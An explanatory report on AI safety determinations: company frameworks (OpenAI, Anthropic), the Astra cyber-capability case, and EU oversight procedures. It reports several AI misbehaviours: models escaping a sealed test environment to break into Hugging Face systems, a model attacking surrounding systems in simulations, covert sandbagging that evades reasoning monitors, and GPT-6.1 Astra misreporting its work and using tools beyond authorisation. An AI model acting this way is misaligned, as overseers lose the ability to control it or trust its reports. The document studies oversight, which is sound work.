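# How review boards decide whether an AI system is safe: decision procedures, named reasons and forecast quality

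## What a safety determination is and who takes part in one

A safety determination is a formal judgement about how dangerous an AI model's capabilities are or whether its safeguards are sufficient. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, make most of these judgements about their own products. A review board is any standing group, inside or outside a company, that makes, recommends or reviews safety determinations.

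The practice dates from September 2023, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a policy of not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies and notes that Californian and European law already refers to such documents.

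Companies at first made these judgements mainly when they wanted to release a model, but they now make them on more occasions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

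### Three separate questions

A determination can answer up to three questions:

1. Has the model reached a capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards?
2. Do the safeguards suffice for a model with that ability?
3. Is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, acceptable?

A company can find that a model has dangerous abilities and also that its safeguards are sufficient. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra was its first to reach the top level of the company's scale for cyberattack ability. It also found Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

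The least technical of the three questions is whether the residual risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal panel assesses the residual risk, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The company may argue that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway, so it could go ahead even after concluding that the absolute risk is high. OpenAI allows itself a narrower version of this argument. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

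### Capability thresholds and safety levels

OpenAI tracks model abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical, and both concern "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

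A model labelled High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model labelled Critical needs them during development, even if no one plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI committed to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified those safeguards. These definitions may change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

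Anthropic used to set its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the baseline, ASL-2, required training against harmful answers, enforcement of the terms of use, and security that could stop opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required protection against persistent attempts at misuse, and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by criminals and other non-state groups. One trigger for ASL-3 was the CBRN-3 threshold, the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

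Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold for biology describe nearly the same ability. But OpenAI grades the model, while Anthropic's ASL levels graded the safeguards, so Anthropic could apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for some models in May 2025. In February 2026 it stopped defining future levels by their safeguards, because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It kept capability thresholds and still uses the ASL labels for existing safeguards.

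### Who takes part

Five roles recur, though companies fill them differently.

| Role | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff who run evaluations and compile a report on capabilities | Subject-matter experts, who also draft the risk report, a periodic document arguing how large the risks are |
| Advising | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company | Colleagues, and usually trusted outside experts, who comment on the draft |
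| Deciding | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |
| Overruling | The board of directors, which can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board; both normally learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve it if it leans heavily on comparison with rivals' risks |
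| Reviewing from outside | Independent evaluators, when OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing | Reviewers whom the trust approves, compulsory only in narrow circumstances |

At both companies, the people who know the evidence best do not make the final decision, and OpenAI's leadership may decide without waiting for its advisers. Outsiders are in an even weaker position. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, Williams and Freund welcomed the new risk reports but concluded that the company would for now be "grading its own homework".

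Elsewhere the roles are often unclear. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In most cases they could not tell who held the final decision or a veto, and seven companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has committed to in writing.

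### Why tests seldom settle the matter

Testers cannot ask a model to build a weapon and see whether it works, so they set tasks that stand in for the danger, such as troubleshooting the laboratory steps in producing a pathogen, and compare the results with a score fixed in advance. OpenAI tries to favour the attacker in these tests by using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best supporting software available. Even so, a low score may understate the model's abilities. Someone may later find better software or prompts, and the model may perform worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

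High scores are also ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) reported when it rewrote its policy that its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

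The threshold for automated AI research was similarly hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy's update log that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but it conceded that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The evidence on Astra was unusually strong. The model scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so its staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it then broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The Critical threshold, however, requires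 such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". People had to infer that Astra could attack "many" systems from its results on a browser and an operating system, which was reasonable in this case.

The safeguards finding involved a similar step. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitoring and other safeguards supplement those refusals. OpenAI sets measures of efficacy for individual safeguards, but its overall standard is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and no test score directly establishes that they do. Both companies acknowledge this limit. OpenAI writes of "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, while Anthropic now asks whether a developer can make a "strong argument" for safety.

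### Two errors, and the finding "cannot rule out"

A board can err by clearing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. The first error may cause irreversible harm, while the harm from the second is easier to overlook. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned users that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. It at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group, which Fortune (2026) described as an attempt to help companies prevent attacks without also empowering attackers. Excess caution in this field also creates safety risks, because defenders go without the tool. Monitoring takes more computing power too, roughly 20% more on the workloads OpenAI's new system covers, according to a company estimate reported by eWeek.

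With the evidence fixed, a board can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Elementary decision theory shows where the balance lies. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the cost of clearing a dangerous model and *H* the cost of holding back a safe one. Holding back is the better choice when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as

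*p* > *H* / (*D* + *H*).

If clearing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the board should hold a model back once *p*, the probability that it is dangerous, exceeds 1%. Its members can therefore be right to restrict a model they think is probably harmless. Companies do not give outsiders the figures to check such a calculation. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies also have a commercial incentive to clear models. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

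Between "reached" and "not reached", a company may find that it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI still restricted the model's network access, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The firm finding that Astra was Critical came 25 days after the announcement.

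Anthropic had already made this a rule in its 2025 policy. To keep the lighter safeguards, staff had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period when nobody could show that a model was close to a threshold, but nobody could rule out the risk either.

"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence more than the model. The August finding would not have been wrong even if Astra had later turned out to fall short of Critical. This makes such findings convenient for a board and hard for anyone else to grade. They are also less persuasive outside the company. Anthropic took precautions on its own models in such cases, but admitted that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other developers or governments to act.

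### A determination as a forecast

Every safety determination is partly a prediction, because a model stays in use long after the tests end. Anthropic's 2025 policy required informal forecasts of how much test results would rise, through further training and better elicitation, before the next full round of testing. The company called the underlying questions open research problems and hoped to improve the forecasts enough to rely on them later.

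Some thresholds include a forecast. OpenAI also applies its precautions for Critical models to any model it expects to reach that level. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Findings on safeguards are predictions about what attackers will do, and because attackers adapt, Anthropic declines to guarantee that its protections will keep meeting its own standard. A judgement on residual risk is a claim about the likelihood of some future harm. An outsider could later score that claim against events if it came with a probability and a date, but neither of OpenAI's announcements about Astra gave a probability.

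### Four choices in the design of a board

Since so much depends on judgement, how a company or government sets up its board can affect the finding. It has to choose a decision rule, which turns members' opinions into the board's finding. The rule can be a majority vote, unanimity, consensus (a procedure that ends when no member still objects) or a decision by the chair. In OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the chair makes any final decision. The company or government also has to choose how much attribution there will be, meaning whether a vote or a reason carries its author's name. OpenAI published the August finding on Astra under the company's name alone, so readers could not tell whether its experts had agreed.

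Membership covers who sits on the board, who appoints them and for how long. OpenAI's leadership appoints its advisers for one-year terms, which it can renew. The mandate is what the board has to judge, by which definitions and with what powers. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if other factors hold the overall pace of progress steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

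## How AI companies reach a determination

OpenAI's rules, which date from April 2025, set out the steps in order and assign each one to a particular group. In 2026 the company had to apply them to Astra, a dangerous model at the top of its scale, so outsiders can compare the written procedure with what OpenAI announced.

### From test results to a recommendation

The *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them, and older models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI publishes their weights. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles whether the rules apply. A covered model then goes through these steps:

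1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, together with anything that affects how to read them, and submit it to SAG.
3. SAG finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive". That means slower evidence, such as laboratory studies, expert attempts to misuse the model, or tests by outside organisations.
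4. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk, and the limits of the information.
5. SAG recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
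7. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

OpenAI fixes indicative scores in advance but publishes no rule for how many tests a model has to pass, so much of the finding is left to judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four biology tests used as indicators of the High threshold, and Astra exceeded the indicative score on three. One of the three was a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print. Astra answered 63% correctly, below the indicative score of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a refusal can hide an ability, which raised Astra's score to 90%. The company also suspected that two of its tests had become too easy to be informative. It treated Astra as High as a precaution,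 and added that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four other tests, and Astra scored below the indicative score on all of them. OpenAI said the indicative scores for the three new tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one new test, models had to predict how readily newly described bat coronaviruses would enter cells through the receptors of various mammals. Astra scored 0.42 against an indicative score of 0.75, so a somewhat lower indicative score would not have changed the result. The gap was much smaller on the older test, about engineering the protein shell of a virus, where Astra scored 0.53 against 0.60.

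A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold also depends on the model doing its best. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, but nearly all of them for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so the test is not evidence that it has ever underperformed unprompted. The result still weakens the reassuring findings about Astra, such as the one on biology, more than the alarming one on cyberattacks, because a model cannot produce a working attack without the ability to do so.

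### Who has the last word at OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members for renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, a role it expects to rotate. According to OpenAI, the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The company publishes no voting rule and no minimum number of members who must take part. The published rules would therefore allow the chair to step in only when members cannot agree, or to listen to them and then decide alone every time.

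SAG has the final say on whether a model is covered, and it approves the accounts of how each kind of harm could happen, but it only makes recommendations about whether to release a model. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, and the framework states that SAG cannot "filibuster", so even a unanimous SAG cannot stop a release. A practical argument for this arrangement is that a dangerous situation may develop faster than a panel can meet. The rules also include a fast track for urgent reports.

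SAG has to exert its influence through the written record. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its own reasoning for the decision. It does not promise to publish SAG's recommendation, so a chief executive could overrule the group without the public finding out, although some employees might.

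Under the framework, when SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, it should look for remedies that reduce the risk while disrupting the release as little as possible. Its objections are therefore likely to be conditions for going ahead. SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but does not have to.

OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. This is useful because later readers can check whether those conditions have arisen. Recommendations from SAG and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate".

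Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. One of its objections is that the new document does not make SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether safeguards suffice. The omission matters because California law penalizes breaches of the newer document. The complaint is fair about the decision procedure, but the newer framework is stricter about the size of the harms it covers. It applies to single incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, thresholds far below those in the older framework's definition of severe harm.

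In November 2026, OpenAI described two reviews, one before staff use and one before release, which add formal decisions at points where it previously had fewer. It is less clear who makes these decisions. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the board's committee, whereas under the 2025 framework SAG assesses every deployment in scope. The looser wording may mean nothing, or it may mean that staff now settle routine reviews themselves and take only the harder ones to SAG.

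### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has controlled the company that builds the models. Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a panel of four, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt the release of an AI system it finds unsafe. Kolter said its concerns went beyond existential dangers to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI systems raise.

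The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) see the processes, review decisions and demand information, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The committee's stronger powers come from agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before they let the company's restructuring go ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements let the SSC require measures to reduce risk, including stopping a release, and provide for a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contractual language, so outsiders cannot tell which actions this right covers or whether the company has to wait for approval before taking them.

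The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model. Kolter also said there had been no pushback.

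The committee has slowed releases, apparently more often by asking questions than by using its formal powers. The testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, omits the models, dates and reasons. The company went along with two requests, but it has not faced an order to cancel an important product, so we don't know whether it would obey one.

The committee's resources are also a concern. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had known of the security failures that led up to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In that incident, OpenAI models under test escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging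 Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Christiano had worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, and would attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. The agreements with the attorneys general required the Foundation to have, by late October, a second director who did not also sit on the company's board, and his appointment appears to meet that requirement. It also gives the committee a member with direct experience of judging models from outside a company.

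### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

The Astra case began while OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It based this conclusion on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Because OpenAI announced the conclusion within a day, it cannot have spent long on a written justification before it acted. The OpenAI governance framework of May also mentions earlier models that the company treated as over a threshold because it could not show that they were under it.

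OpenAI immediately announced extra monitoring and restricted access. Later in August it said it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical.

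In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had no updated framework when it called Astra Critical, and argues that the company was improvising safeguards when it already needed them. OpenAI can reply that the new requirements were in force before the large run resumed, which was the purpose of the rule. But it wrote those requirements while it wanted to continue training and release this model, so they were easier to fit to the product than standards set a year earlier would have been.

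#### The evidence for "Critical"

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. OpenAI gave Astra an objective, source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public one, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. An attack on a hardened operating system took less than 12 hours.

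An outside laboratory, Irregular, found a similar jump in ability but a lower limit. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

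One way to reach the Critical threshold is to be able to attack many hardened critical systems without human help, so Irregular's result bears directly on it. That result does not refute OpenAI's, because one working attack proves that an ability exists, while a failed attempt may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. However, it leaves more doubt about whether the model could attack many such systems. The system card reports both sets of results but does not explain how OpenAI weighed them. Calling the model Critical was probably still right, since a mistaken rating would only have caused some delay and friction for users.

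#### The decision to release

On 1 September, in the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. A new wave of attempts to break them was still under way. By 3 September, when the model came out, the company reported that it had run new rounds of automated attacks to validate the improvements.

The argument for release relied heavily on Astra's better behaviour. In a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. On the other side, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

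The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found the same weakness. In its tests, Astra obeyed instructions about what its written reasoning could contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The institute did not test directly whether Astra evades monitors, and it ran out of time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's leadership accepted a model that seemed better behaved but was harder to check. The merit of that decision depends on how far the tests of behaviour can be trusted. OpenAI itself cautioned that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings, and that the results were limited by signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

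#### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model trained to respect limits may give up too easily, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy in this way.

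The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had pulled Astra 6.1. According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, researchers raised concerns during internal testing that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

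The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its conduct. Jain's reasons did not include any new dangerous ability, so the case does not fit neatly into a procedure built around capability thresholds. However, the *Preparedness Framework* lists reliable obedience to instructions as one of the claims that can support a finding of sufficient safeguards, and a model that oversteps its authority undermines that claim. OpenAI may have reasoned this way, but its public explanation was about a general "bar" for safety and alignment, and the reports of the decision do not mention a finding under the framework.

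The decision still counts in the company's favour. It gave up a release planned for October, in a competitive market, over faults that customers might have tolerated. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for this but objected that a private company should not make the decision. The call was "seemingly unilateral", and a company with that power could also choose to release the model.

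#### Who decided

| Date in 2026 | Determination | Whom OpenAI identified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | "We"; the listed author is OpenAI |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards suffice for release | "We" |
| 3 September | Confirmation of both findings in the system card | "We" for the capability finding; SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination for the safeguards |
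| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra will not be released | Saachi Jain gave the reasons; Altman commented |

The public record matches the chain in the framework only in the system card's account of the safeguards finding. OpenAI wrote there that an internal Safeguards Report had informed SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards sufficed. The two bodies apparently reached the same view, but OpenAI did not say there what conditions SAG attached, whether any member disagreed, or whether Altman or a delegate signed off. For GPT-6.1 Astra, a named person gave the public specific reasons, which is better than an anonymous "we", but explaining the decision does not show that this person made it. The announcements also do not mention any role for the SSC in these determinations.

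### Anthropic: two officers and a trust

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 assigns the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both have to agree, either can block a release, whereas at OpenAI one person decides, the chief executive or a delegate. But the people who comment on Anthropic's draft risk report are chosen for that report, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a standing panel whose members serve fixed terms.

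The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a decision only when it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' risks. Requiring approval here is sensible because that argument lets the company go ahead despite a high absolute risk, and competitive pressure makes it tempting. The trust otherwise influences decisions slowly and indirectly, by helping to choose the directors.

A company may have to base its determination on the judgment of its own staff. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey. It reported in the model's system card that none of the 16 participants thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting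 software. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

Some participants had at first given answers more favourable to the model. Anthropic went back to them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. Checking whether people understood a question is reasonable, but the check is neutral only if the people who gave the reassuring answer are questioned just as closely, since they may have misread the threshold too. The sixteen participants were employees who used the model every day and knew it well, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release it. The finding was probably correct, because the model was then far from managing weeks of loosely defined work, but outsiders could not independently confirm it.

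### Other companies

Four other large developers described their decision procedures more briefly in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft's procedure was the closest to OpenAI's. Staff submitted their assessments with a recommendation, which had to argue that the remaining risk was low or medium and that the benefits outweighed it. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, then decided. Google DeepMind required a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and the "appropriate governance function" judged whether it was adequate. Meta presented its researchers' findings to senior decision-makers.

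xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relied more on numbers. It aimed, for example, for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects, and it assigned a "risk owner" to each area of risk. A numerical limit of this sort is easy for outsiders to check and leaves an executive less room to argue. Its weakness is that it measures only what the test measures. A model could refuse 96% of the requests in a test set and still give substantial help to an attacker who is patient enough to keep rephrasing.

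Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and gave them overall marks of 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in other companies' frameworks. OpenAI's rules are clearer than most about who makes the final decision, but readers can't tell from the Astra announcements who approved the release.

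## How governments and public expert panels reach a determination

Governments have mostly let the company that built a new AI model make the first judgement about whether it is safe. They differ in what they require the company to document, who may examine the evidence, and whether an official can stop a release. The European Union has the most detailed public rules. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

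### The European Union: the company decides and then explains

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details open, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

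The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes the acceptance of risk a separate step with its own rules. A company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. It then adds a safety margin and decides whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. The margin must account for tests that understate the model's abilities, later improvements, attackers who get round the safeguards, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. If the risks are not acceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has taken measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the release, and has repeated the assessment.

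Under the Code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and justifies the result. Still, a signatory has less freedom than it would have under its own policy alone, because an unfavourable finding blocks the release. It is also harder to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little to a danger that rivals create anyway, because the Code's test is whether the model's own risks are acceptable. A company could try to write the comparison with rivals into its criteria, but it would then have to defend those criteria to the regulator.

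The company must explain its decision in a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the company accepts the risks, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided, including whether outsiders had any influence. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months even if none does. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also calls for a statement of the conditions under which the justification for accepting risks would fail.

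The Code also divides responsibility for risk among several levels of the company. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk and to put monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development, since those roles conflict. The rules on explaining the decision are weaker because they do not mention votes or internal disagreement. A company could probably satisfy them by describing its procedure, without revealing that half of its advisers had objected.

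### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The report is normally due by the day the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report with its reasons and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, so the Office may see the full evidence three weeks after the public gets the model. Everyone else may see only a summary, which companies have to publish only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

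The European Commission can overrule a company's determination, but only after the company has made it, when the model may already be in use. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares reported shortly before that date. Under the AI Act, the fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

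Much depends on whether the Office has the staff to read these reports critically. In a July 2025 statement, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, because its staff always had urgent deadlines. The enforcement powers began a year later.

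### How the EU's scientific panel issues an alert

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, even if no company has reported a problem. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify the provider and set out the facts and reasons.

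The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve two-year renewable terms, and it needs a different level of support for each kind of action:

| Action | Support needed | With 60 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a public hearing with interested parties | Three members, after which the chair may request it | 3 |
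| Ask the Commission to demand information from a company | At least one third of the members | 20 |
| Issue a qualified alert | A simple majority of the members | 31 |

The regulation sets no separate quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. A quorum is hardly necessary for alerts, because they require a majority of all members, not only of those who vote. An absent member therefore has the same effect as one who votes against. If 40 members took part, 31 of them, or more than three quarters, would have to support an alert. This is a demanding rule for a part-time panel. It makes false alarms less likely, but it also means that some justified alerts will not be issued.

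The panel's own rules of procedure could change this. They must cover voting "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel could use this method for alerts, absent members would help a proposal pass instead of blocking it. The regulation lets the panel add more specific procedures for alerts but still requires at least a simple majority, so it is debatable whether silence would be enough.

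A bigger weakness is that when the Commission obtains documents from a company at the panel's request, only the rapporteur (the member leading the task) and the two contributors the regulation provides for each task may see them. In a panel of 60, 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without having read the most important documents. The restriction protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but a majority of 31 could in practice reflect the judgement of three people whom the others trust.

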